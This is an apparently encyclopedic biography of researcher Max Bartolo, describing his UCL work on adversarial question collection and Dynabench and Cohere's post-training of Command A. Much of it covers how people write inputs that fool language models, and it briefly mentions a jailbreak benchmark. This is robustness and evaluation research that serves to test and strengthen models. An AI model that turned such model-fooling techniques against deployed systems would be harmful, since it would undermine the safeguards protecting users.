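# Max Bartolo: Doctoral Research at UCL, Work with Meta AI, and the Command Models at Cohere

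## Education and career

Max Bartolo is a researcher in natural language processing. He earned his doctorate at University College London (UCL), where he studied how to make language models fail and how to train them on those failures. He went on to lead work on Command, the family of language models that the Canadian company Cohere builds for businesses. Much of his research concerns dynamic adversarial data collection, in which people write examples while a model answers live, and keep the ones it gets wrong. Researchers then retrain the model on those examples and can repeat the process.

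### Training and testing a language model

A language model is a neural network that estimates which word or piece of a word comes next in a text. Developers usually build one in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model goes through a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and predicts each piece from the pieces before it. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to give the actual next pieces a higher probability. For a text x₁, x₂, …, training minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t. The model learns grammar and many facts this way, but it only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since web pages contain both.

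Post-training comes after pre-training and teaches the model to follow instructions and give preferred answers. It often starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers to given prompts. Developers then gather preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, marked with the one that a person or model judged better. They can use these pairs to train a reward model that scores answers, then use the scores to train the language model further or to filter its training examples. Around 2020, when Bartolo published his first work on adversarial questions, researchers usually fine-tuned a pre-trained model for a single task, such as answering questions about a passage.

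Developers test a model by running it on a benchmark, a set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Most benchmarks are static, meaning that the items stay the same from one model to the next. On *Data-centric ML*, the web page of a working group that Bartolo helps to run, MLCommons lists the known faults of static benchmarks. They saturate quickly, as models reach the top of the scale and their scores no longer distinguish them. Developers can also overfit to them, the metrics are imperfect, and the items contain annotator artifacts, which are regularities unintentionally left by the people who wrote them.

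Artifacts can inflate a model's test score. If nearly every passage in a reading test contains only one date, a model can answer "when" questions by picking out the date, and it will score very well. But if a passage contains two dates, the model has no way to choose between them. Such a model lacks robustness, which is the ability to stay accurate on inputs that are unusual, differently distributed or designed to trick it. A benchmark can miss this defect entirely if the same people wrote its training and test items, because the shortcut works on both. People who use the model may write differently from the annotators, so the accuracy they get may be much lower than the published figure.

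### Bloomsbury AI, UCL and Facebook AI Research

The biography for Bartolo's public talk *Building Robust Enterprise-Ready Large Language Models* lists earlier research at Bloomsbury AI, a London start-up, and at Facebook AI Research and DeepMind, but gives no dates. The earliest entry on his page in dblp, a computer-science bibliography, is a 2018 paper on conversational machine reading, written with Marzieh Saeidi, Patrick Lewis, Sebastian Riedel and four others. It examines how a system can apply written rules to a particular person's case, for which the system may need to ask that person a question before answering. In 2019 he published a workshop paper with Kamil Tylinski and Alastair Moore on using pre-trained models to assign litigation codes to text.

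Bartolo did his doctorate in UCL's natural language processing group, under Pontus Stenetorp and Riedel. In *10 Slides on Human Feedback*, a seminar for the University of Cambridge, Bartolo (2024) described its subject as the adversarial robustness of language models "with humans and models in the loop". A model in the loop is the model that annotators try to defeat while they write examples. He had finished the doctorate by the time of the seminar, on 8 November 2024. His speaker biographies do not give the thesis title or the year of the degree, and dblp, whose list runs to May 2024, has no entry for a thesis.

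For *Beat the AI* (2020), Bartolo, Alastair Roberts, Johannes Welbl and both supervisors had annotators try to write reading-comprehension questions that a live model would get wrong. A second 2020 paper, which Welbl led, studied undersensitivity, where a model gives the same answer even after someone changes the meaning of the question. Adversarial researchers usually look for the opposite weakness. In 2021 Bartolo joined Maximilian Mozes, Stenetorp and others in comparing the word substitutions that people use to mislead a text classifier with those that algorithms find. He also worked with Yao Lu, Moore and the two supervisors on how the order of a few worked examples in a prompt can heavily affect the accuracy of a model's answers.

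Bartolo's collaboration with Facebook AI Research, now part of Meta AI, appeared in print in April 2021 with the preprint of a paper on Dynabench, a web platform for dynamic adversarial data collection. Douwe Kiela is the first of its nineteen authors and Bartolo the second. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, from the same month, addressed the method's main practical drawback, that paying people to outwit a model is expensive and so keeps the datasets small. Bartolo, Tristan Thrush, Robin Jia, Riedel, Stenetorp and Kiela instead generated adversarial questions by machine, and were the first to use such data to make question-answering models more robust against human adversaries. In December 2021 the same six followed it with a paper on generative annotation assistants, models that suggest questions to annotators as they work.

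Bartolo has also taught at UCL. The undated biography for his enterprise talk describes him as a former adjunct teaching fellow, while the one on the MLCommons page, also undated, says that he lectures there.

### Cohere

No biography gives the date on which Bartolo joined Cohere. He was listed at UCL in a workshop programme in July 2022 and at Cohere for the Cambridge seminar in November 2024, so he probably moved between those dates. His research interests did not change abruptly when he changed employers. In *Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection and LLMs*, a seminar at the University of Edinburgh on 26 April 2024, Bartolo (2024) reviewed evidence that models trained on adversarially collected data are more robust and considerably harder for people to fool. He also noted the higher cost of each example, and proposed to discuss how the same ideas might help in developing large language models.

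Bartolo's biography for the Cambridge seminar describes him as "leading the post-training team (Command)" at Cohere. The MLCommons page says he leads the "Command modelling team", which works on adversarial robustness and the general capabilities of large language models. The biography for the enterprise talk uses the same phrase, and is probably the later of the two dated descriptions because the talk covered Command A, which Cohere released in March 2025. "Modelling" could include more than post-training, or the two names could refer to the same team. All three descriptions agree that he led a group working on Command. None attributes a particular decision about the models to him, and the Command A report lists dozens of authors.

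It is not clear where he works at the end of 2026. The last statement with an exact date is in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Reasoning, Robustness, and Human Feedback in AI* (2025), a podcast episode of 18 March 2025, which introduced him as "Dr. Max Bartolo from Cohere". The enterprise talk, from the spring of 2025 or later, also places him there. His profile at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, *Max Bartolo*, lists the Command A report among his papers but gives no employer. *Max Bartolo*, an index page on CSAuthors, lists the titles and venues of his publications up to May 2025, but not his affiliations. It counts at least 32 papers from 2018 onwards, though several are counted twice, once as a preprint and once as the published version.

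### MLCommons and the 2022 workshop

Alongside these posts, Bartolo has done a lot of organising, mostly for Dynabench. The platform moved from Facebook to MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that develops machine learning benchmarks. When MLCommons announced the move, Dynabench had more than 1,800 registered users, who had contributed over 500,000 examples, all freely available. Bartolo was an original contributor to the consortium's Dynabench working group and became its co-chair.

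MLCommons later merged the Dynabench group with another project, DataPerf, to form a working group called Data-centric Machine Learning Research, with Bartolo, Lilith Bat-Leah and Praveen Paritosh as co-chairs. The announcement is undated but refers to a 2023 conference paper as recent. Dynabench collects new examples by having people try to fool a current model. DataPerf evaluates the quality of training and test sets, and the algorithms that build or improve them. Its first round consisted of five challenges. The working group wants to know whether the field would progress faster if researchers collected data dynamically, with people and models in the loop, than it does with static datasets. Its plans include adding three tasks a year to Dynabench, running three workshops a year at the large machine-learning conferences, and finding funding for this work.

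Bartolo was also one of six general chairs of a workshop on dynamic adversarial data collection, held on 14 July 2022 at NAACL, the conference of the North American computational linguistics association. The proceedings, *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection* (2022), list the others as Hannah Rose Kirk of Oxford; Pedro Rodriguez of Facebook's research laboratory in Seattle; Katerina Margatina of Sheffield; Thrush, by then at Hugging Face; and Jia, by then at the University of Southern California. Stenetorp, Kiela and Adina Williams advised them. The chairs wanted papers on how to motivate people to look inventively for a model's weaknesses, how people and models could work together to produce useful data, and how this interaction affects accuracy, robustness and fairness.

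In one contribution, Sudeshna Das and Jiaul Paik tested the robustness of four programs that find the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ran the programs on altered versions of five English datasets. One version had no capital letters, and another had words capitalised at random. They also replaced names with names of a different kind, such as a person's name with a place name, and moved names to random positions. They concluded that the programs relied too much on capitals and made poor use of the surrounding words. Ordinary tests had barely revealed this, because edited news text is capitalised correctly.

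The workshop also had a shared task, a competition that several teams enter under common rules. Bartolo introduced it, and the winners presented their work afterwards. A team of twelve called "longhorns" contributed a paper on systematic ways to fool a question-answering model.

The organisers also gave a platform to Sam Bowman of New York University, who criticised part of their programme. He accepted that adversarial collection is useful for gathering training data, finding the conditions under which models fail, and comparing models live, but argued that it is nearly impossible to build a good static benchmark with it. Writers who look for failures produce an odd mixture of questions that may not resemble the task the benchmark is supposed to represent. The method can also distort rankings. If the writers keep only the questions that model A gets wrong, a new model similar to A will do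 badly on them almost by construction, while a model of a different design with just as many faults elsewhere will score higher. Jason Phang, Bowman and two colleagues had a paper at the same workshop on whether such test sets are fair. Bowman's objection is serious for anybody who collects adversarial questions once and then uses them for years to rank models. It has much less force against collecting them for training, which was the purpose of a large part of Bartolo's doctoral work.

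Bartolo had already written papers with many members of the workshop's committee. Leaving out duplicate preprints, dblp lists seven papers with Stenetorp and seven with Riedel, from the reading-comprehension work to the annotation assistants. Kiela and Thrush each co-wrote six, including Dynabench, DataPerf and Winoground, a 2022 test of whether models that handle both images and text can tell apart two captions with the same words in a different order. Williams co-wrote four and Jia three. Bartolo worked with Rodriguez on Dynatask (2022), a framework that lets other researchers set up their own tasks on Dynabench. He worked with Kirk and Lora Aroyo of Google, one of the workshop's invited speakers, on DataPerf and on Adversarial Nibbler, a project begun in 2023 in which members of the public look for prompts that lead image generators to produce harmful pictures.

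## Collecting questions that defeat a model, at UCL and Meta AI

In a reading-comprehension test, a model gets a passage and a question about it. Bartolo's doctoral work mostly used the extractive form of this task, in which the answer is always a continuous run of words from the passage. The standard dataset was Stanford's SQuAD 1.1, which has about 87,600 training questions on Wikipedia passages. By 2020 the best models scored higher on it than the human benchmark. They often relied on shortcuts, such as finding the sentence that shared the most words with the question.

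### Beat the AI

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) added a live model to the procedure that had produced SQuAD. A paid worker read a passage, wrote a question and highlighted the words that answered it. The model then answered the question from the passage, without seeing which words were highlighted, and a program compared the two answers. If they were similar enough, the model won and the worker tried another question. Otherwise the worker won, and other people checked the question.

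The program measured similarity with the F1 score, which depends on how many words the two answers share. Precision, P, is the share of the model's words that also appear in the worker's answer. Recall, R, is the share of the worker's words that also appear in the model's answer. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the passage reads: "Ada Brandt designed the bridge in 1931, but the council let her assistant, Tom Reyes, supervise construction." The worker asks who ran the building site and highlights "Tom Reyes". If the model returns "her assistant, Tom Reyes", two of its four words match, so P = 0.5. Both of the worker's words appear, so R = 1, and F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or about 67%. The model won if it scored above 40%, so it wins here. If it returns "Ada Brandt", F1 is zero and the worker wins. The low threshold stopped workers from winning just because the model had started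 or ended a correct answer at a different word.

Bartolo and his co-authors ran the procedure against three models, all trained on SQuAD. BiDAF, a design older than pre-trained language models, had an F1 of 77.5% on SQuAD's validation questions. BERT, a pre-trained model, reached 90.3%, and its successor RoBERTa reached 93.6%. Workers beat BiDAF 59.4% of the time, BERT 47.1% and RoBERTa 44.0%. With each model, the researchers collected 10,000 questions for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. These 36,000 questions became the AdversarialQA dataset. They cost about $27,000, including the cost of training and checking workers.

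The workers' questions shared fewer words with the passage than SQuAD's did, and more often required the reader to recognise a paraphrase, compare two things or combine facts from several sentences. They were also harder for people. When another worker answered the test questions, the F1 against the original answer was 78.5% for the questions that had beaten BiDAF and 73.7% for those that had beaten RoBERTa. Some failures were specific to one trained copy of a model. By construction, the BERT model used to collect the questions got none of its test questions exactly right, but a copy retrained on the same data with a different random seed got 18.9% right.

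To see what a model could learn from such questions, they trained each model on 10,000 examples at a time and tested it on all the datasets. For comparison, they used 10,000 SQuAD questions on the same passages. Natural Questions consists of questions people typed into Google, with no model in the loop. RoBERTa's F1 scores, in per cent, were as follows:

| Training questions | SQuAD test | BiDAF test | BERT test | RoBERTa test | Natural Questions |
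|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 62.8 |
| Written to beat BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 66.9 |
| Written to beat BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 63.6 |
| Written to beat RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 61.6 |

Training on questions that had defeated BiDAF, a far weaker model, improved RoBERTa's performance on the questions that had defeated RoBERTa almost as much as training on RoBERTa's own set did. Adversarial data can therefore remain useful when a better model appears. But the stronger the model used to collect the questions, the worse RoBERTa did on ordinary SQuAD questions after training on them. Training on all of SQuAD and all three adversarial sets avoided this problem. RoBERTa then scored 86.9% on SQuAD, compared with 86.3% after training on SQuAD alone, and its score on the questions written to defeat it rose from 26.7% to 52.7%. BiDAF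 hardly benefited from adversarial data. When trained only on adversarial questions, it scored more than 30 points lower on SQuAD and did not improve on the questions that had defeated it.

### Dynabench

A model trained on its own failures has new weaknesses, which people can then look for. Facebook launched Dynabench on 24 September 2020 to let researchers repeat this cycle in public. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) argued that how easily people can fool a system is a better measure of its quality than a static benchmark.

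The case against static benchmarks rested partly on how quickly models saturated them. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) gave the example of GLUE, a collection of language tasks that its creators had described as beyond the methods of the day. Models saturated it within a year and soon topped the leaderboard of its harder successor, SuperGLUE. Yet the same models failed on simple examples written to test them.

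Each round on Dynabench starts with one or more of the best current models in the loop. People write examples to fool the models, and other people check the ones that succeed. The platform opened with four tasks: question answering (with AdversarialQA as its first round), sentiment analysis, hate-speech detection, and natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one statement follows from another. By the time of the 2021 paper, the four tasks had about 268,000 examples in total. The validated error rate, which is the number of confirmed model errors divided by the number of examples, ranged from 33% for inference to 44% for hate speech. These rates cannot be used to rank the tasks by difficulty, because the models and interfaces differed.

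The hate-speech project ran for four rounds, starting with a RoBERTa model trained on 470,000 hateful and abusive statements. The project hired trained analysts instead of casual workers to write posts that the model would misclassify. In the later rounds, the analysts also rewrote about half of their posts, changing as little as possible to make a hateful statement harmless or a harmless one hateful. The model's error rate fell from round to round, and the final version scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests.

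Kiela and colleagues accepted many criticisms of the method. Workers might write unnatural text, or concentrate on one weakness while the model lost what it had learned earlier, and no current model can represent future ones. They recommended mixing adversarial with ordinary data, using several different models as adversaries, and testing on every earlier round. An adversarial inference example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for two ordinary datasets. They hoped that each example would be more valuable and that the benchmarks would last longer.

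Two additions in 2021 made the platform more general. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) let researchers upload a model for the platform to run in the cloud, instead of reporting their own scores. It measured memory use, speed and robustness as well as accuracy. Dynatask, which Facebook AI (2021) released that September, let outsiders set up their own tasks with little programming. Bartolo said in the announcement that it made adversarial collection "considerably more accessible to the research community". The later paper, *Dynatask* (2022), presented it as support for benchmarking from start to finish, since the field had long put too little money and effort into collecting data.

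### Generating the questions by machine

Having people write adversarial questions remained expensive, even with easy-to-use software. In their 2021 work on synthetic data, Bartolo and colleagues used their existing AdversarialQA questions to train a program to write similar ones. The program worked in four stages.

1. *Choosing passages.* The passages came from SQuAD and, in a larger version, from other Wikipedia articles. The team removed any passage that shared a run of eight words with the test data.
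2. *Finding possible answers.* A model gave every span in the passage a probability of being a good answer. For a span from word i to word j this was σ(sᵢ · eⱼ / √d), where sᵢ and eⱼ are lists of d numbers that represent the two words as a start and an end, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. Because it scored each span separately, it could propose answers that overlapped.
3. *Writing questions.* BART, a text-generating model, wrote one question for each answer. It had learned from AdversarialQA and 10,000 SQuAD questions. In a hand-checked sample of 30, 93% of its questions were valid, compared with 70% when it had learned only from the questions written to beat RoBERTa.
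4. *Filtering and relabelling.* Six question-answering models, trained with different random seeds, answered each question. If at least five gave the intended answer, it stayed. If at least two agreed on some other answer, that became the new label. The rest went out.

Relabelling matters because the usual filter deletes every question that a model gets "wrong". That would have removed many of the difficult questions the project was meant to produce, including some whose only problem was a wrong label.

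The team trained RoBERTa on 314,811 synthetic questions and then on the human-written data. A larger version added 1.5 million questions on other Wikipedia passages and raised the average F1 on AdversarialQA by 3.7 points over the human data alone. It also did better on nine of twelve datasets from MRQA, a collection that tests question answering across different kinds of text. But even with the best filtering, a model trained only on synthetic data scored 6.6 points lower on the BERT test questions than one trained on the human data.

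The researchers then assigned paid workers at random to different models, without telling them which was which, and offered $0.50 for every confirmed failure. Workers fooled the model trained on human data 17.6% of the time. The rate was 8.8% with the smaller synthetic set and 12.3% with the larger one. The two synthetic versions scored almost the same on the fixed adversarial tests, so those scores would not have predicted which was harder to fool.

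### Suggesting questions to annotators

*Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) kept human question writers but gave them a generative annotation assistant. The worker marked an answer, and the assistant proposed a question that the worker could accept, edit, replace or ignore. In some settings the assistant proposed the answer too. The team varied the assistant's training data and whether it first offered the questions it rated most probable, those the question-answering model got most wrong, or those on which that model was least confident. They collected 2,000 checked examples in each of twenty settings and trained a new model on each set.

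Workers tried to fool a model called ELECTRA that had already been trained on synthetic adversarial questions. Without an assistant, they took a median of 61.5 seconds per example and fooled it with 1.86% of their questions. The best fooling rate with an assistant was 9.53%, about five times as high, but this setting saved only five seconds per example. The fastest adversarial setting took 38.5 seconds, a saving of 37%, and had a fooling rate of 5.63%. It used an assistant trained on AdversarialQA that offered its most probable questions and suggested answers.

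Compared with unassisted adversarial data, data from that fastest setting raised a model's score by 6.1 F1 points on the BERT test questions and 3.8 on the RoBERTa ones, but lowered it by 3.3 on the BiDAF questions and 2.9 on the MRQA collection. None of the fifteen assisted settings with an adversary matched unassisted collection on either of the last two tests. The assistants made collection much faster and helped models answer the hardest questions, but the models did somewhat worse on other questions.

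### Does the data help outside adversarial tests?

*Beat the AI* had compared its new questions with SQuAD questions that other people had written years earlier, so differences between the workers could have affected the result. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by randomly assigning workers to try to fool BERT, try to fool ELECTRA, or write questions with no model. All three groups used the same 10,000 short Wikipedia passages and earned the same base pay, with a bonus of $0.15 for each question that fooled a model. The study took seven months, cost about $50,000 and involved 984 workers. The criticism came from within the Dynabench project, on which Kaushik and Kiela had both worked.

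On the AdversarialQA tests, models usually did better after training on adversarial data. RoBERTa, for example, got 9.1 percentage points more answers exactly right on the RoBERTa questions after training on questions that had fooled BERT than after training on the same number of ordinary questions. But on nine of the twelve MRQA datasets, BERT did significantly better with ordinary training data, by more than ten points on six of them. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, it got 35.1% exactly right with ordinary data and 23.5% with questions that had fooled it. The clearest exception was DROP, which is itself an adversarial dataset.

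Kaushik and colleagues also trained models on a random sample of all the questions workers wrote to fool BERT, including those that failed. These models usually did better than models trained only on the successful questions, which counts against the rule in *Beat the AI* of keeping only questions the model got wrong. The workers had learned to avoid what BERT did well. One set of ordinary questions had 148 beginning with "when", while the matching set of successful adversarial questions had 50. A model trained only on the successful questions would therefore see few questions about dates, although ordinary readers often ask them.

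The annotation-assistant study, which also assigned workers at random, found the opposite on MRQA. With 2,000 questions and no assistant, adversarial collection gave an average F1 of 58.8%, compared with 52.0% for ordinary collection. Bartolo and colleagues pointed out that adversarial data tends to help most when there is little of it. The passages and the opposing model also differed, so the cause of the disagreement is uncertain.

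Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that earlier studies had stopped too soon. They switched to natural language inference and used only ten paragraphs so they could afford twenty rounds. One group of workers had no model, one faced a model that never changed, and one faced a model the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 statements. The researchers and five other specialists wrote about 1,000 test examples without a model in the loop. Bartolo, who was not an author, gave feedback and helped annotate the test set.

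Ordinary data was best for the first four rounds, which makes it harder to explain the MRQA disagreement by dataset size alone. Its benefit then levelled off, and by round twenty the group with the updated model had produced the best training data. A model trained on that data made 26% fewer errors than one trained on ordinary data and reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people. Adversarial examples cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues judged them better value because a few of them improved accuracy more than many ordinary ones.

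This answers only part of the objection, because the test examples, though not adversarial, concerned the same ten paragraphs as the training data. On two outside inference datasets, the models from all three groups did about equally well, and no better than the study's starting model. Many rounds of adversarial collection can thus cover a known subject more thoroughly than ordinary collection. But neither study gives much reason to expect that adversarial data alone will prepare a model for unfamiliar text, and the mixed training that *Beat the AI* tried in 2020 is still the safer choice.

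### What became of the method

The models in these experiments date from 2020 or earlier and are far weaker than those of 2026, so their error rates are now of historical interest. The DADC Workshop's 2022 competition still used extractive question answering. Under its rules, set out in *The DADC Shared Task* (2022), each team of annotators submitted 100 questions through Dynabench, and the team with the highest validated error rate won.

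After MLCommons took over Dynabench, the platform also hosted the DataPerf challenges. On an undated page, the working group says it plans to introduce a major task on safety and adapt the platform for experiments with large language models. It is unclear how much of this the group carried out, or whether anyone still collects data on Dynabench in 2026.

Criticism of static tests has continued beyond the original tasks. Hawks (2025) argued in *MLCommons Science Benchmarks* that these tests are losing relevance as models, data and uses change. Adversarial testing has also moved towards safety. In October 2025 MLCommons announced a benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give answers that its developers trained it to refuse.

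## How Cohere post-trained the Command models

Cohere sells AI systems to companies and governments. Its products include the Command models, search models, and North, a platform for AI agents that, according to Cohere's *North 2*, runs wherever the customer keeps its data. Command R came out in March 2024, and the larger Command R+ followed. VentureBeat reported that their successor, Command A, continued Cohere's focus on using software tools and on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model searches a set of documents and bases its answer on what it finds.

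Cohere released Command A on 13 March 2025. It has 111 billion parameters, covers 23 languages and runs on two data-centre GPUs. Cohere said that comparable models often need as many as 32. In *Introducing Command A*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) took such selling points as a sign of what Cohere's customers value.

Cohere's April 2025 technical report, *Command A*, describes how the company trained the model of that name and Command R7B, a much smaller model with a similar design. Its comparisons use rival models from 2024 and early 2025, which are now well behind the best.

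### Six experts and two mergers

Developers usually post-train a single model on a changing mixture of data. Cohere instead gave each main skill to a separate team, which trained its own copy of the model. It then merged the copies by combining their parameters into one model. The post-training process had six stages.

1. *A general instruction model.* The company taught the pre-trained model to follow instructions, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with preference data. Of the four preference methods it tried, it kept SRPO, which trains a model both to write answers and to improve them. The aim is a first answer so good that the model's own revision cannot better it.
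2. *Six supervised experts.* Teams fine-tuned six copies of that model, for code, safety, retrieval, mathematics, multilingual work and long documents.
3. *The first merger.* The company combined the six experts into one model.
4. *Six reinforcement-learning experts.* Teams made six new copies of the merged model and trained them by reinforcement learning, in which a model's answers earn numerical rewards and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.
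5. *The second merger.* The company combined these six as well.
6. *Polishing.* It trained the result further to improve its style and to repair damage from merging.

Each team trained separately, so it could choose a reward that suited its subject. The code team scored a program by the share of automatic tests it passed, so passing a fifth of them earned 0.2. An answer with no code earned −1. A program can also check answers in mathematics, but not in safety or multilingual writing, so the safety and multilingual teams used preference pairs.

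To stop a model from drifting too far in pursuit of reward, the company subtracted a penalty. For an answer y to a prompt x, training aimed to raise the average of

R(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

R is the reward, π is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, and π₀ is the probability that a fixed reference model gives it. A larger β keeps the model in training closer to the reference model.

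The teams also needed different data. In mathematics, examples written by models worked better than those written by people. Newly invented coding problems helped small models but hardly improved large ones, which still needed human annotators and reworked versions of existing examples. A few wrong mathematical solutions did little harm in supervised fine-tuning but mattered much more in preference training, where a mistake can teach the model to prefer the wrong answer.

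### What merging gained and cost

Cohere tried several ways of merging and settled on the simplest, a weighted average:

θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + w₆θ₆

Each θᵢ is the full list of one expert's parameters, and the weights add up to 1. With two experts weighted 0.75 and 0.25, a parameter that is 0.30 in the first and 0.10 in the second becomes 0.25 in the merged model. More complicated formulas brought no significant improvement.

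The main gain was that teams could work at the same time, each with its own data and settings, and the company could rebalance the skills afterwards by changing six numbers, without retraining. The merged model takes no more memory than one expert. On average it scored only 1.8% below the experts, and most measures stayed within 2.5% of the best expert's score. Merging preserved retrieval and general ability best and code worst.

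Raising one expert's weight lowers the others', and Cohere found it hard to predict which skills would get worse. It chose the weights using rules of thumb and by trying many small changes. Because the company tracked about 500 measures, testing the merged models took far more computing than making them. Experts could also interfere with one another, sometimes only because their training data was formatted slightly differently. The teams therefore gave every expert some data from the other subjects, and accepted slightly weaker experts if they merged better.

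After a merger, a short round of supervised fine-tuning at a tenth to a twentieth of the usual learning rate brought many scores back to the experts' level or above. Even so, people liked the merged model much less than these scores would suggest. Cohere had annotators compare its answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 800 prompts, counting a tie as half a win. Before polishing, the merged model won 43.2% of general comparisons, 41.4% of reasoning comparisons and 30.0% of code comparisons. After polishing, Command A won 50.4%, 51.4% and 46.8%.

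To polish the model, Cohere generated four answers to each prompt and fine-tuned the model on the one that its reward model scored highest. It then alternated between training on stored pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers and training on new answers that the model wrote during the process. Each round often corrected setbacks from the one before, and Cohere continued until human preference for the model's answers stopped rising.

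### From ratings to training data

Cohere collected much of its general instruction data in a loop between models and people. A model wrote prompts on a range of mostly business subjects, then wrote two answers to each prompt with different amounts of randomness. An annotator rated both. If one answer was better but fell short of the top rating, the annotator rewrote it. The conversation then continued in the same way.

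Suppose a prompt asks for a three-sentence summary of a contract. The first answer is accurate but runs to five sentences, and the annotator rates it 4 out of 5. The second leaves out the termination date and gets a 2. The annotator then shortens the first answer to three sentences, and this rewrite becomes an example for supervised fine-tuning. Any two of the three versions with different ratings can also form a preference pair. Cohere discarded ties and used the remaining pairs to train both Command A and the reward model.

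In a second loop, the newest version of the model wrote answers and the reward model scored them. Cohere built new training examples from the scores, retrained the model and repeated the process. The company kept human answers for prompts that the models still handled badly.

Cohere says it combined machine-written prompts with human annotation and tried different ways to sample and filter them, citing the 2021 paper by Bartolo and five colleagues on synthetic adversarial questions. The citation links this procedure to his doctoral work, in which a model also wrote questions and a filter removed some of them. But the Command annotators rated and corrected answers rather than trying to defeat a model, so this was not dynamic adversarial data collection. The citation also does not show who designed the procedure.

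### The reward model

To turn human choices into scores, Cohere used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the probability that the annotator chooses A is about 82%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice. If the annotator chose A, this loss is 0.20. If the annotator chose B, it is 1.70, and training pushes B's score up and A's down. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same probability.

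Cohere also allowed for uncertain choices. In its most reliable data, it set the target probability at 0.999 for pairs with a preferred answer. For ties in that data, the target was 0.5, which pulls the two answers' scores together. For many other pairs, the target depended on how strongly people had preferred one answer.

Reward models memorised their data so readily that their performance collapsed when Cohere trained them on the same examples twice. Cohere therefore trained them in two stages, first on about 4 million lower-quality examples that a group of other reward models had relabelled, then on about 350,000 high-quality examples, using smaller parameter updates.

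The resulting reward model scored 92.7% on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. It averaged 72.3% on RMB, another test of reward models. The gap is a reason for caution because Cohere used this model to filter data, choose training answers and reward the language model. If it misjudges some kind of answer, the error can affect each of these steps.

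### Adding written critiques

Bartolo worked on a way to train reward models with fewer human ratings, described in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues, 2024). A language model wrote a short critique of each answer, and the reward model read the prompt, the answer and the critique before scoring the answer. The critiques were meant to direct the reward model to errors and missed instructions, and away from superficial features such as length.

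The team had 5,000 human-labelled pairs of answers. They compared critiques from six language models and built reward models on three starting models. The table shows the percentage of RewardBench pairs that some of these reward models ranked correctly. The Command base model had only been pre-trained, while Command R had already been trained on a large amount of preference data. "Hard chat" consists of trick questions in which the worse answer looks attractive.

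| Starting model | Source of critiques | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command base | None | 24.9 | 69.3 | 60.0 | 71.8 |
| Command base | Command R+ | 30.7 | 71.5 | 61.8 | 81.4 |
| Command base | GPT-4 Turbo | 38.3 | 79.6 | 68.8 | 85.3 |
| Command R | None | 38.6 | 73.9 | 75.1 | 90.3 |
| Command R | Command R+ | 30.7 | 77.0 | 64.1 | 72.8 |
| Command R | GPT-4 Turbo | 38.0 | 82.5 | 74.1 | 87.1 |

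Critiques helped the base model in every category, and better critics helped more. When training started from Command R, critiques improved only the hard chat score. Ye and colleagues described this as limited improvement, but critiques from Command R+ lowered the reasoning score by more than 17 points. The ordinary chat scores were also worse than guessing, which suggests 5,000 pairs were too few for that category. With 10,000 pairs, ordinary chat accuracy rose to about 91%.

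The researchers then varied the amount of data. Training on 5,000 pairs with critiques from Command R+ worked about as well as training on 90,000 without critiques. With critiques from GPT-4 Turbo, 5,000 pairs worked better than 200,000 without, so the paper estimates that one pair with a good critique is worth about 40 pairs without one. The advantage of Command R+ critiques had largely disappeared by 200,000 pairs.

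The method therefore looks most useful to a developer with little preference data and a strong model to write critiques. The team did not train a language model with these reward models, so their effect on its answers is unknown. Cohere does not mention critiques in its account of the Command A reward model.

### When preference training goes too far

Some methods skip the reward model and train directly on preference pairs. The best known is Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), which minimises

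−log σ(β [log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋))])

Here y₊ is the better answer, y₋ is the worse one, and σ is the function in the Bradley-Terry formula that turns a difference into a probability. The change in an answer's log-probability since training began replaces its reward score.

The loss can therefore improve even as the model becomes less likely to give the better answer. Suppose the log-probability of the better answer falls by 2 and that of the worse one by 5. The difference in square brackets is then 3, so the loss improves, but the model is only about a seventh as likely as before to give the better answer. Several developers, including Meta with Llama 3.1, added a term to the loss to keep the probability of the better answer high.

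In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Shi, Land, Bartolo and two colleagues tested whether models perform better when they give preferred answers a high probability. They trained versions of Command R with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, using DPO and two related methods, with six settings for each method. One dataset was public and had 62,600 training pairs, and the other was Cohere's own and had more than 100,000. The researchers used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of five other models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

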